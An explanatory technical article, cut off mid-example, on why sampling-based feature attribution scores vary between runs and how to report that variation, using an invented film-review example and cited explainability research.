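# Random variation in feature attributions based on sampled counterfactual inputs, and how to report it

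## Why the same explanation can come out differently twice

Feature attribution is a way to explain a machine-learning model's output for one particular input. It assigns each feature of that input a number, called the attribution score, that represents the feature's effect on the output. A feature may be a word in a review, a region of an image or a column in a table. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these scores to justify decisions and to guide the staff who review them, usually as a ranked list of the features that mattered most.

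For many methods, the scores depend partly on chance. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom a classifier turns down. The explanation comes from SHAP, a popular attribution method that divides a prediction among the features. In one run (a complete computation of the scores with fresh random numbers), the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In a second run, with the same trained classifier, applicant and decision, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. SHAP replaces the values of removed features with values from randomly sampled rows of data, and different rows can lead to different scores. Hwang and colleagues call single runs "realizations of a distribution". Scores can vary for the same reason when a generative model supplies the replacement values, for example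 a language model that proposes a word for a gap in a sentence.

### A removed feature needs a replacement

These methods find out what a word contributes by removing it and seeing how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) traced 26 existing methods to this idea in *Explaining by Removing*. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine (such as its prediction or its error), and how they condense the results into one score per feature.

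Removing a feature is difficult because most models accept only complete inputs. A credit model trained on sixteen columns cannot run on fifteen. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) describes three workarounds from earlier work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. The first is to label the feature as unknown, which few classifiers allow. The second is to retrain the model without the feature, which is infeasible for large networks and images. The third, which is the practical one, is to simulate the feature's absence by replacing its value with values it might have had and averaging the model's predictions over them.

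A classifier can still process a sentence with a word missing, but the sentence is often ungrammatical. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a classifier that rates every ungrammatical sentence as negative. Deleting the last word of "It's a masterpiece." would turn the rating negative, but so would deleting many other words, whether or not they carry any sentiment. In a negative review, many deletions would leave the rating unchanged, so even a damning word could appear irrelevant.

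Covert and colleagues list the replacements used to fill the gap left by a removed feature: zeros, grey pixels, a blurred copy of the region, values from other rows of the data, and samples from a generative model. A constant such as zero takes little compute, but Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* that it produces sentences unlike anything in the training data and so yields misleading scores. This is the main argument for using a generator, a model or distribution from which one samples replacements that fit the rest of the input. For text, the usual generator is a masked language model, which fills a blank in a sentence with words that suit the context. For images, it is a model that paints in a missing region. Either kind can return a different replacement each time, so the score can vary by chance from one run to the next.

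### Two uses of the word "counterfactual"

A counterfactual input is the original input with one or more features replaced. Chang, Creager and colleagues (*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, 2018) use the term this way for images with filled-in regions, and they point out that the filling-in is random. A counterfactual input is one the model being explained might have received instead, and it need not change the model's decision.

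Elsewhere in the literature, a "counterfactual explanation" is the result of a search. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describes such explanations as minimally altered versions of the input that lead to a different predicted outcome. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that a slightly smaller loan would have been approved. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) give a small example with three features, each either 0 or 1. The classifier returns 1 if the first two features are both 1 or if the third is 1, and 0 otherwise. The input (1, 0, 0) therefore gets 0. Changing either the second or the third feature alone flips the result, so the search ends with these two altered inputs, the closest ones with a different outcome.

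For the same case, sampling averages over every replacement drawn, with equal weight on those that leave the output unchanged, whereas a search for the smallest change discards them. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the second feature is replaced with 0 or 1. A 0 leaves the output unchanged and a 1 raises it by one, so the output rises by 0.5 on average.

The two tools can also differ in what they tell us about a given feature. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes that the closest decision-changing input may differ from the original in any set of features. If that set leaves out the feature of interest, the explanation may contain no information about how the output varies with that feature. Attribution scores are meant to provide that information, so from here on "counterfactual" refers to the sampled inputs used to compute them.

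### One word and three possible replacements

In this invented example, the model being explained is a sentiment classifier that returns the probability that a film review is positive. It returns 0.92 for the review "The acting is superb", and the feature of interest is the word "superb". A masked language model receives the sentence with that word blanked out and fills the blank with one of three words. A real language model would spread its probability over thousands of words, but three are enough to show the problem.

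| Replacement | Probability | Classifier's output | Drop from 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| "passable" | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| "wooden" | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Write x for the original input, f(x) for the explained model's output and x′ for a counterfactual input sampled from the generator given the rest of the sentence. One such sample is a draw. The effect in a single draw is

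D = f(x) − f(x′).

A positive D means that the original word raised the output compared with its replacement. D is a random variable, meaning that its value depends on chance and each possible value has a probability. Here, D can only be 0.02, 0.42 or 0.72.

The expectation of a random variable, written E[D], is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities:

E[D] = 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.27.

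This is the target quantity, the fixed number that the score would reach with unlimited draws. Averaging the outputs first gives the same result. After replacement the classifier returns 0.65 on average, and 0.92 − 0.65 is again 0.27. Harbecke and Alt propose a score calculated this second way, as the prediction for the original text minus the average prediction over replacements, weighted by the language model's probabilities.

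No single draw can produce 0.27. An analyst who draws once gets 0.02 with probability 0.6 and concludes that "superb" hardly matters, or gets 0.72 with probability 0.3 and concludes that the whole rating depends on it. Two analysts who each draw once get different scores with probability 0.54, even though neither has made a mistake and the classifier has not changed.

With three replacements one would simply do the sum and be finished. With a full vocabulary the sum needs thousands of calls to the classifier for every word in the text, and for an image region the possible replacements are far too many to list. The usual way round this is Monte Carlo estimation, that is, estimating an expectation by averaging random samples. The attribution score is then the mean of n draws:

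score = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ) / n.

Zintgraf and colleagues do this for images. For each patch of pixels, their algorithm samples a replacement and runs the classifier on the altered image. It repeats this a set number of times, averages the predictions and compares the average with the original prediction. They used ten samples because they saw no significant difference with more. Harbecke and Alt sampled 100 times per word.

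### The spread of the draws and the error of their average

Two different numbers describe the variation in such a score, and people often confuse them because both have "standard" in the name.

The first concerns individual draws. The variance of D is the expected squared distance between D and its expectation. The three possible values lie 0.25 below, 0.15 above and 0.45 above 0.27, so

Var(D) = 0.6 × 0.25² + 0.1 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.45² = 0.1005.

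The square root of the variance, 0.317, is the standard deviation across draws. It is easier to read than the variance because it is on the same scale as the classifier's probabilities. In this example, a draw typically differs from the target quantity by more than the size of that quantity.

Drawing more samples does not shrink this standard deviation, because it describes how the classifier responds to the words that the generator supplies for that position. It also does not depend on the original word, "superb". The output for the original review is constant, so all the variation in D comes from f(x′), and the language model never received the original word. If that word were "dreadful", the standard deviation would still be 0.317, although the target quantity would be quite different. Harbecke and Alt report this standard deviation as a separate measure and describe it as the sensitivity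 of a position in the text.

They also show that the invented numbers are plausible. Their classifier correctly labels the fragment "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. When they resampled the word "forced" 100 times, "familiar" came up nine times and left the probability of a negative label at about 1. "Warm" came up four times and cut that probability to 0.0007. "Bold" came up twice and left it at 0.63. The largest standard deviation for any word in the fragment was 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a quantity between 0 and 1.

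The second number concerns the average. If somebody repeated the entire computation many times, each time with n fresh draws, the averaged scores would themselves vary, and the standard error measures by how much. For independent draws the variances add up, so the sum of n draws has n times the variance of one draw. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves Var(D)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

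standard error = standard deviation across draws / √n.

Averaging even two draws makes extreme scores less likely. The chance of a score as low as 0.02 falls from 0.60 to 0.36, because both draws must now return "wonderful", and the chance of 0.72 falls from 0.30 to 0.09. Scores in between, such as 0.37, become possible. With one draw, the standard error equals the standard deviation, 0.317. It falls to 0.100 with 10 draws and 0.032 with 100. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, halving it takes four times as many draws.

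Suppose an analyst averages 100 draws, gets a score of 0.27 and adds a margin. The analyst could report 0.27 ± 0.317, using the standard deviation of the individual effects, or 0.27 ± 0.032, using the standard error of the score. Both are defensible if the reader knows which margin is given. A reader who mistakes the standard deviation for the standard error will think that even the score's sign is in doubt, although the sampling has estimated the score quite precisely. A reader who makes the opposite mistake will think that every replacement lowers the output by roughly 0.27, when none does. The standard error is the relevant measure for the disagreement in the loan case, because each SHAP run there already averages over many background rows and the averaged results differ.

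### Methods that return the same score every time

Some attribution methods, such as replacing each word with a fixed marker for unknown words or computing a gradient, involve no sampling and give identical scores on every run. This consistency can make them seem preferable.

Suppose an analyst in the running example always inserts the language model's most probable word, "wonderful". The score is 0.02 every time, so its standard error is zero, but it is 0.25 away from the target quantity. An analyst who always inserts "wooden" gets an equally stable 0.72. A fixed marker would give some other constant, which would depend on how the classifier responds to a symbol that may rarely appear in ordinary reviews. Each of these numbers correctly measures one particular swap, which is fine if the analyst cares about that swap, but no single swap can represent the whole range of words that might have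 been there.

Computing a gradient involves no replacement. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as the numbers that encode the input change by an infinitesimal amount. This makes some sense for an image, since a very slightly brighter picture is still a picture. Harbecke and Alt object that language is discrete, so no word is infinitesimally close to "superb" and the gradient describes the classifier at points that correspond to no text.

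Integrated gradients, a widely used refinement, brings a reference point back in. The method starts from a baseline input b, moves in a straight line to the actual input x and accumulates the gradient along the way. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The first factor shows how much depends on b. Where a feature has the same value in the input and in the baseline, its score is zero whatever the model does with it, so a black pixel gets no credit against a black baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compares several baselines for medical data, among them zeros, a blurred copy of the input and counterfactual inputs from a generator. It also describes an extension that averages over a whole distribution of generated baselines. When an implementation estimates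 that average from a limited sample, the variation between runs comes back.

Even a stable score can depend heavily on the reference the analyst chose before the computation began. On a standard set of film-review sentences, Harbecke and Alt found that their resampling scores had an average correlation of 0.52 with scores from deleting the word, 0.47 with scores from replacing it with the unknown-word marker and 0.35 with integrated gradients, where 1 would mean perfect agreement up to scale. These correlations don't show which method is right, and Harbecke and Alt concede that no general test for explanation methods exists.

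Fixing the seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, has a similar effect on a sampling method. A colleague can then reproduce the result exactly to check the work. But if the first run used one draw and returned 0.72, every rerun with that seed will also return 0.72, and the score will be no closer to 0.27.

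## Stating what the score is meant to estimate

The score of 0.27 for "superb" depends on choices that the analyst made before the first draw. The analyst took replacements from a language model conditioned on the rest of the sentence, measured the effect as a difference between two probabilities, and summarized the effects with a mean. If the analyst changed any of these choices, the score would still converge with more draws, but to a different number.

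Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, draw this distinction for data attribution, which scores training examples instead of input features. Methods for that task often produce incompatible rankings. Li and colleagues argue that the methods estimate different quantities, which is a more fundamental cause than the approximation error researchers commonly blame, and that better approximation cannot remove the resulting disagreement. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly argue that every feature attribution method makes assumptions and that its scores have meaning only relative to them.

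### Replacements that fit the context and replacements that ignore it

A generator can draw replacements conditionally, so that they fit the features that stay in place, or independently of those features. The language model in the film-review example draws them conditionally. In the loan example, SHAP drew them independently, taking values from randomly sampled rows whether or not they fit the rest of the application.

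Write S for the coalition, the set of features kept at their original values, x_S for those values and X for a random input from the data. The expected output after replacement is

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

independent: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

where X_rest in the second line follows its overall distribution whatever x_S happens to be. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if the features are mutually independent. Other authors call the first version observational and the second interventional or marginal. In the running example, suppose an independent generator chose among "wonderful", "passable" and "wooden" with equal probability. The target quantity would then be 0.39 instead of 0.27.

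The difference matters most when features are correlated. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the model f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The score is the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates. It is the average amount by which v(S) rises when the feature of interest joins the coalition, taken over every possible order of adding the features. Independent replacement gives scores of 1, 2 and 3, which are the model's coefficients.

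Suppose the second and third features have correlation ρ. Under conditional replacement, adding the second feature before the third raises the expected output by 2 + 3ρ, because its value also carries information about the third. Adding it after the third raises the expected output by only 2 − 2ρ. Its score is the average of these, 2 + ρ/2, and the third feature's score is 3 − ρ/2. At perfect correlation both features score 2.5, although their coefficients are 2 and 3.

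A feature can even receive credit when the model never uses it. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to US health-survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index. Independent replacement gave body mass index a score of exactly zero, while conditional replacement gave it some credit because it correlates with features the model uses. That credit looks like an error to someone who wants to know what the model computes, but it may be what someone needs when checking whether a model relies indirectly on a protected characteristic.

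Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and they support this with two tests. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and set each applicant's features to the average value one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when the rankings came from independent replacement. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the independent score equals the change from setting that feature to its mean. The second test used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40, because they spread credit among correlated genes that the fitted model had partly ignored.

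Independent replacement also evaluates the model at implausible combinations of features, where the output has little practical relevance, according to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, add that outputs for unfamiliar inputs depend partly on accidents of training, such as the random initial weights. The Shapley value is the only division of credit that satisfies a certain set of axioms, but those axioms do not determine which replacement method to use. As *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out, analysts can apply the Shapley value to different versions of v(S) and get different scores.

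### When the generator puts the original word back

Conditional replacement has a weakness of its own. A good language model will often propose the very word that the analyst removed, and such a draw has no effect at all. If the generator returns the original word with probability q, then

E[D] = (1 − q) × (mean effect of the other replacements).

The invented table omits "superb" from the possible replacements. If the language model had returned "superb" half the time and divided the other half in the same proportions as the table, the score would have been 0.135.

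Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, regard this as a serious flaw. In the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT, a widely used masked language model, gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so no classifier could give the word a score above 0.0003 on the probability scale. Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random numbers three times, and the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero. The problem also occurs outside set phrases, as BERT's top suggestion matched the missing word about 49%, 60% and 65% of the time on their three datasets.

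Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, answers that if the context makes a word almost certain, the word itself adds negligible information. That describes the target quantity fairly, but most people mean something else when they ask whether a classifier relies on a word. One could exclude the original word and rescale the other probabilities, but the score for "hot" would then depend entirely on replacements to which BERT assigns very low probability, such as "compressed". Pham and colleagues warn that this brings back the unnatural text that the generator was supposed to avoid.

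### Generator bias

Even when the analyst has chosen conditional replacement, the generator only approximates the distribution that the analyst wants. Write p for the intended probabilities and g for the generator's. The mean of the draws converges on the sum of g × D over all replacements instead of p × D, so the error that remains is

generator bias = Σ (g − p) × D.

The number of draws does not appear in this formula. Suppose that in real reviews of this kind "wonderful", "passable" and "wooden" would occur with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The intended target is then 0.31, and the generator's value of 0.27 is 0.04 too low. With 100 draws, the standard error is 0.032, nearly as large as the bias, so the bias might go unnoticed. With 10,000 draws, the standard error falls to 0.003, but the estimates still centre on 0.27 instead of 0.31.

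Harbecke looked for this bias where he expected to find it, in a task that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Language models have learned mostly from grammatical text, so they tend to fill gaps with words that make the sentence grammatical. In "John paid me against the book", for example, the generator often replaced "against" with "for", which made the sentence acceptable. Among sentences that the classifier labelled correctly and with high confidence, the mean score per word was 0.275 for ungrammatical sentences and 0.038 for grammatical ones. Harbecke cautions that the two groups need not have equal scores even with a perfect generator, since there are many more ways to write an ungrammatical sentence than a grammatical one. Still, one would expect a difference in this direction if the generator rarely produces bad grammar.

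Cruder ways of removing features can cause a similar distortion. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes medical scans in which masking unimportant regions pushed the classifier towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

An analyst can avoid generator bias by defining the target as the mean effect over BERT's own replacements. The claim then holds only for that version of BERT with those settings. Filtering the sampled replacements by meaning also changes the target, as does compressing SHAP's background data to a few representative rows.

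### What to keep from the distribution of effects

The mean is only one summary of the effects. Harbecke and Alt define two, which they call OLM (for occlusion and language modeling) and OLM-S, where the S stands for sensitivity. Let w be a replacement word, p(w) its probability under the language model given the rest of the sentence, and f(w) the classifier's output with w in place. With μ = Σ p(w) f(w),

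OLM = f(x) − μ

OLM-S = √( Σ p(w) (f(w) − μ)² ).

OLM is the mean effect from the running example, and OLM-S is the standard deviation across draws.

OLM compares the actual word with the average alternative, which can give scores a surprising sign. Harbecke's classifier correctly rates "good film, but very glum" as positive, and OLM gives "glum" a positive score. This is because the language model replaced "glum" with "bad" in 26 of 100 draws, and the classifier gives "good film, but very bad" a positive probability of only 0.003. Those draws lower the average that "glum" is compared with.

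OLM-S measures how much the classifier's output depends on the choice of word at a position, even where OLM is zero. For example, OLM would be zero if the review said "decent" instead of "superb" and the classifier returned 0.65. Both measures are zero at the full stop in Harbecke's example, because the language model restored it in all 100 draws. Harbecke suggests reporting OLM-S alongside OLM, but does not recommend it as a measure of a word's relevance, since the original word does not enter the formula.

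Two further summaries suit other purposes.

| Summary | Value for "superb" | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect (OLM) | 0.27 | How the word compares with the average alternative |
| Standard deviation (OLM-S) | 0.317 | How much the output depends on the word chosen here |
| Maximum effect | 0.72 | How far the worst alternative lowers the output |
| Share of changed decisions | 0.3 | How often an alternative reverses the label |

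The maximum may be the right choice for a safety check, where a single bad replacement matters, but it is awkward to estimate by sampling because the largest effect seen can only stay the same or rise as more words are drawn. In the running example, the chance of having drawn "wooden" is 0.3 after one draw and 0.97 after ten, and once it has been drawn the maximum cannot rise further. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, most of them very improbable in any given gap, so the sample maximum may keep rising as long as sampling continues. It is better to limit the maximum in advance to a fixed set of words, such as the 50 most probable.

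The share of changed decisions is easier to estimate, since it is the mean of a variable that equals 1 when the label changes and 0 otherwise. But it ignores the size of the change in the classifier's output, so a fall from 0.92 to 0.51 is not counted, while a fall to 0.49 is. The share can also depend on how the classifier labels ties. The replacement "passable" returns exactly 0.50, so the share is 0.3 if the classifier labels such a review positive and 0.4 if it labels it negative. For the word "forced" in their negative review, Harbecke and Alt list the replacements that were drawn more than once. These account for 43 draws, 19 of which reversed the label.

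### Averaging before or after taking log-odds

Many methods measure effects in log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, lists the attributed quantity, such as a probability, a log-likelihood or a loss, among the things an analyst must name before a score has a definite meaning. With log-odds, the analyst must also decide whether to average before or after converting the probabilities.

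One option is to average the probabilities and then take log-odds. The average output after replacement is 0.65, so with natural logarithms the score is

log-odds(0.92) − log-odds(0.65) = 2.44 − 0.62 = 1.82.

The other is to take the log-odds of each output and average those:

2.44 − (0.6 × 2.20 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1.39)) = 2.44 − 0.90 = 1.54.

Jensen's inequality explains why the two differ. For a convex function g, whose curve bends upwards, the average of g(X) is at least as large as g of the average of X. For a concave function, whose curve bends downwards, it is at most as large. The log-odds curve is convex above 0.5 and concave below it, and the outputs here lie on both sides, so the inequality alone doesn't determine which score is larger. Comparing the curve with the straight line that touches it at 0.65 shows where the difference comes from. If log-odds followed this line, averaging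 before or after taking log-odds would give the same score. The curve lies 0.48 above the line at 0.90, 0.04 above it at 0.50 and 0.03 below it at 0.20. The average of these gaps, weighted by the probabilities of the three words and counting the last gap as negative, is 0.28, which is the difference between the two scores.

Both orders are valid. The first compares the original prediction with a single prediction made without knowledge of the word. The second averages over individual swaps, and outputs near 0 or 1 can dominate that average. For example, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 are practically the same prediction, but their log-odds differ by 4.6.

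The two orders behave differently in small samples, though. The second score is a plain mean, so its expected value is 1.54 with any number of draws. The first takes the log-odds of an estimated average, and since the log-odds curve is not a straight line, random errors in that average do not cancel out. Its expected value depends on n:

| Draws per score | Expected score, averaging probabilities first |
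|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 1.82 |

With one draw, averaging before or after taking the log-odds gives the same score. Repeating short runs and averaging their scores reduces the noise but can estimate the wrong quantity. The average of a thousand one-draw scores will be close to 1.54. To estimate 1.82, one has to pool the probabilities from all thousand draws and take the log-odds once at the end.

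OLM-S also has a small-sample bias. With two draws, its formula gives 0.16 on average, about half the true value of 0.317. The usual correction, dividing the sum of squares by n − 1 instead of n, raises the average to 0.22. This is still too low because the square root is concave (Jensen's inequality).

Input marginalization, published by Kim and colleagues, averages probabilities first. It weights the classifier's probability for each replacement word by BERT's probability for that word, sums the results and takes the log-odds of the total. They use base-2 logarithms, which would turn 1.82 into 2.63. They sum over the vocabulary instead of sampling from it, so their scores have neither sampling noise nor small-sample bias. Replacing that sum with a few draws will introduce both.

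Kim and colleagues save computation by skipping every word with a probability below 0.00001 and rescaling the remaining probabilities. Pham and colleagues kept only the ten most probable words, which covered 81% to 92% of the probability depending on the dataset, and reached the same conclusions. Dropping words also changes the quantity being estimated, though usually not by much. In the running example, dropping "passable" and rescaling the probabilities of the other two words changes the mean effect from 0.27 to 0.25.

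### When the score comes from a search

Some methods use the generator inside a search and report what the search found. The image method of Chang and colleagues looks for the smallest region of an image that keeps the classifier confident when a generator repaints everything else. Its output is a map θ with one number per pixel, the probability of keeping that pixel. The search tries to minimise

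L(θ) = E[ −log-odds(repainted image) + λ × (size of the region kept) ],

where λ sets the price of keeping more pixels. All values of θ start at 0.5. At each step, the program draws a batch of random masks from θ, samples infills for the removed pixels, runs the classifier and adjusts θ to lower the loss. After 300 such steps it stops and returns θ.

The expectation in this formula takes the log-odds of each repainted image first and then averages over draws, the order that gave 1.54 above. The map estimates the θ that minimizes this average, so a pixel's value is not its mean effect on the output. A pixel that the classifier uses heavily can end up near zero if other pixels supply the same information at a lower penalty.

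A photograph might show two identical birds, either of which is enough for the label "bird". The search penalizes keeping both birds more than keeping one, so one run may settle on the left bird and the next on the right. Averaging many runs would put about 0.5 on each bird, which describes neither solution. The rule that the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws also does not apply to the map, because sampling more infills per step makes the adjustments less noisy but a search can still stop early or settle on one of several good solutions. The adjustments are also slightly biased. Masks switch pixels fully on or off, so Chang and colleagues need a smooth approximation to compute a gradient.

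Repeated runs show whether the search tends to produce similar maps. Chang and colleagues ran theirs with four random seeds and obtained similar-looking maps, but four maps compared by eye are weak evidence of stability. They also found that using fewer than four masks per step gave unsatisfactory maps, which they attributed to noisy gradients. Even close agreement between runs would not show that the map is right, since all the runs share the same λ, generator and approximation.

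An analyst can still get an ordinary estimate, with a standard error in the usual sense, by holding the final mask fixed, sampling new infills and averaging the classifier's log-odds over them. The infills must be new because the search favoured masks that happened to do well on the old ones. The same applies to text, where Hase and colleagues search for the set of words that best preserves the classifier's confidence when the rest of the text is replaced.

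### Fixed seeds and temperature zero

Fixing the seed removes the variation between runs, but it does not make the estimate more accurate. With 100 draws, the error is typically still about 0.032, and it is the same in every run. The seed belongs in the write-up, but agreement between two runs with the same seed is not evidence of precision.

The second way is to lower the generator's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours probable words. At temperature T, the generator raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Unlike fixing the seed, lowering the temperature changes what the score estimates. The mean effect is 0.27 at temperature 1. At 0.5, "wonderful" has a probability of 0.78 and the mean effect drops to 0.17. As the temperature approaches zero, the score approaches 0.02, the stable value obtained by the analyst who always inserts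 the most probable word.

Using a generator's average prediction instead of random samples also gives a stable score, and Chang and colleagues found that one of their image generators worked better this way. But the classifier then runs on one averaged infill, and its output for an average image generally differs from its average output over many images, by the reasoning behind Jensen's inequality.

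Researchers sometimes also use a single replacement to save computing time. Pham and colleagues did this when they combined BERT with LIME, an attribution method that removes many words at once. Averaging over several candidates for every gap would have been too slow, so they inserted only the most probable word, reasoning that it already had most of the probability. But a word's share of the probability can be very different from its share of the effect. In the running example, "wonderful" has 60% of the probability but contributes only 0.012 to the mean effect of 0.27, which is less than 5%.

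## Finding where the variation comes from

The standard error of 0.032 for 100 draws covers only the random variation in which words the language model returns. The attributions will also change if an analyst retrains the classifier or scores other reviews, and sampling more replacements may not reduce that variation. Before drawing more samples, it helps to know which source causes most of the variation.

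### Six sources of chance

The table lists the sources in the order in which they enter a computation.

| Source | What differs between runs | Do more draws reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the explained model | Initial weights, choice and order of training data | No |
| Training of the generator | The probabilities it gives to replacements | No |
| Choice of inputs | Which reviews or images the analyst scores | No, only more inputs do |
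| Choice of coalitions | Which sets of features keep their original values | Only if the new draws come with new coalitions |
| Draws from the generator | Which replacements come up | Yes |
| Sampling of the explained model's own output | Which answer the model gives to the same input | Yes, if each new draw gets a fresh answer |

Whether an error bar should include variation from training the explained model depends on the claim. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, distinguish auditing a trained model from using one to learn about the world. A bank that must explain a rejection has one classifier, so the scores a retrained version would give are irrelevant. A climate researcher who asks what drives rainfall uses the model only to learn about the weather, and another model of nearly the same accuracy may give a very different explanation. Marx and colleagues trained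 neural networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 handwritten digits and computed pixel scores for the same image of a 2. The range of plausible scores for each pixel narrowed as the training set grew.

Retraining many times does not always expose the error. In a simulation by Marx and colleagues, the outcome depended on only one of three features, but a second correlated strongly with it. They fitted a linear model to each of 100 subsamples of the data and calculated each feature's importance. The models consistently underestimated the importance of the feature that mattered, so the results clustered around the wrong value.

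Generator bias is a fixed error as long as the analyst uses the same generator. Changing the generator between runs makes the scores vary, because a retrained language model assigns different probabilities to the replacements and the scores converge to different values.

The choice of inputs adds variation to a claim about how much the classifier relies on "superb" in film reviews generally, because the analyst can score only a sample of reviews, and 10,000 draws for one review give no information about the others. A claim about a single review does not have this source of variation. Coalitions matter only for Shapley-value methods. In a credit model with sixteen columns, each feature has 32,768 possible coalitions of the other fifteen, so programs usually sample them. If a program samples 50 coalitions, taking 1,000 draws for each does not reduce the variation that comes from using only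 50.

The sentiment classifier always returns the same probability for the same review, so it adds no variation. A language model that samples its answers does, and fixing the seed may not prevent this if the model runs on a provider's servers. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, had a language model write and then improve programs that solve visual puzzles. They repeated one configuration eight times with the same search seed and the same initial programs. The score still differed between runs on 23 of the 120 puzzles, and they attribute this to the provider's model answering identical requests differently.

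### Two nested stages

Suppose the explained model is a language model that outputs "positive" or "negative" for each review. As in the running example, the probability of "positive" is 0.92 for the original review and 0.90, 0.50 and 0.20 after the three replacements. The analyst sees only the answers. The generator supplies K counterfactual inputs, and the explained model produces R answers for each, so the second stage is nested in the first.

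Let Y be 1 for a positive answer and 0 for a negative one. Write m(x′) for the probability of a positive answer to the counterfactual input x′, and μ for the average of m(x′) over all replacements, which is 0.65. The distance of one answer from μ splits into two parts:

Y − μ = (m(x′) − μ) + (Y − m(x′)).

To get the variance, square both sides and take the expectation. The squares of the two brackets remain, plus twice their product. For any given x′ the first bracket is a constant and the second averages zero, so the expected product is zero. What is left is the law of total variance:

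Var(Y) = Var(m(x′)) + E[Var(Y | x′)].

The first term is the variance between counterfactual inputs. In the example it is 0.1005, the same as Var(D). The second is the average variance within a counterfactual input. A yes-or-no answer with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so

within = 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.127.

The two add up to 0.2275. As a check, a single answer to a random counterfactual input is positive with probability 0.65, and 0.65 × 0.35 is also 0.2275.

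Averaging R answers to one counterfactual input divides the within term by R. The between term stays the same, because all R answers concern the same replacement word. Averaging over K independent counterfactual inputs then divides both terms by K:

Var(score) = between/K + within/(KR).

The same 100 answers can therefore give very different precision.

| Counterfactual inputs (K) | Answers for each (R) | Standard error |
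|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.319 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.048 |

With ten counterfactual inputs, the standard error cannot fall below 0.100, no matter how many answers the analyst collects for each input. The best way to split a budget between sampling more inputs and collecting more answers per input also depends on what each costs.

The calculation so far treats the original review's probability of 0.92 as known. If the analyst instead estimates it from ten answers, the score's variance grows by 0.92 × 0.08 / 10, or 0.0074. That is more than three times the variance from 100 counterfactual inputs with one answer each (0.0023). Every comparison uses the same ten answers, so reducing this part of the variance requires more answers to the original review, not more counterfactual inputs.

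Coalition sampling can also be a nested stage. In *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, Jia and Pei (2026) use Shapley values to measure how much each of ten data providers contributes to a model. In each round, they draw a random sample of records from every provider, then add the providers in many random orders, which determine the coalitions. With 100 orders per round, increasing the number of rounds from 10 to 200 cut the variance of the average score by about 94% to 95%, and they conclude that the sampling of records is the main source of variation.

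This result does not support that conclusion, because K, here the number of rounds, divides both terms of the nested formula. A twentyfold increase in K therefore removes 95% of the variance whichever term is larger. Changing the number of orders is more informative. With 200 rounds, going from 100 orders to 1,000 cut the variance by 89% on synthetic data and by 41% on wine-quality data. If the random orders had caused all of the variance, the cut would have been 90%. At 100 orders, then, the random orders seem to account for nearly all of the variance on the synthetic data and a little under half on the wine data.

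### Estimating the two components

In practice, the analyst doesn't know the probabilities in the running example and has to estimate both components from the answers. This requires at least two answers per counterfactual input. Suppose the analyst takes ten counterfactual inputs, asks for ten answers to each, and counts the positive ones.

| Replacement | Times drawn | Positive answers out of ten |
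|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 6 | 9, 9, 10, 8, 9, 9 |
| "passable" | 1 | 5 |
| "wooden" | 3 | 2, 1, 3 |

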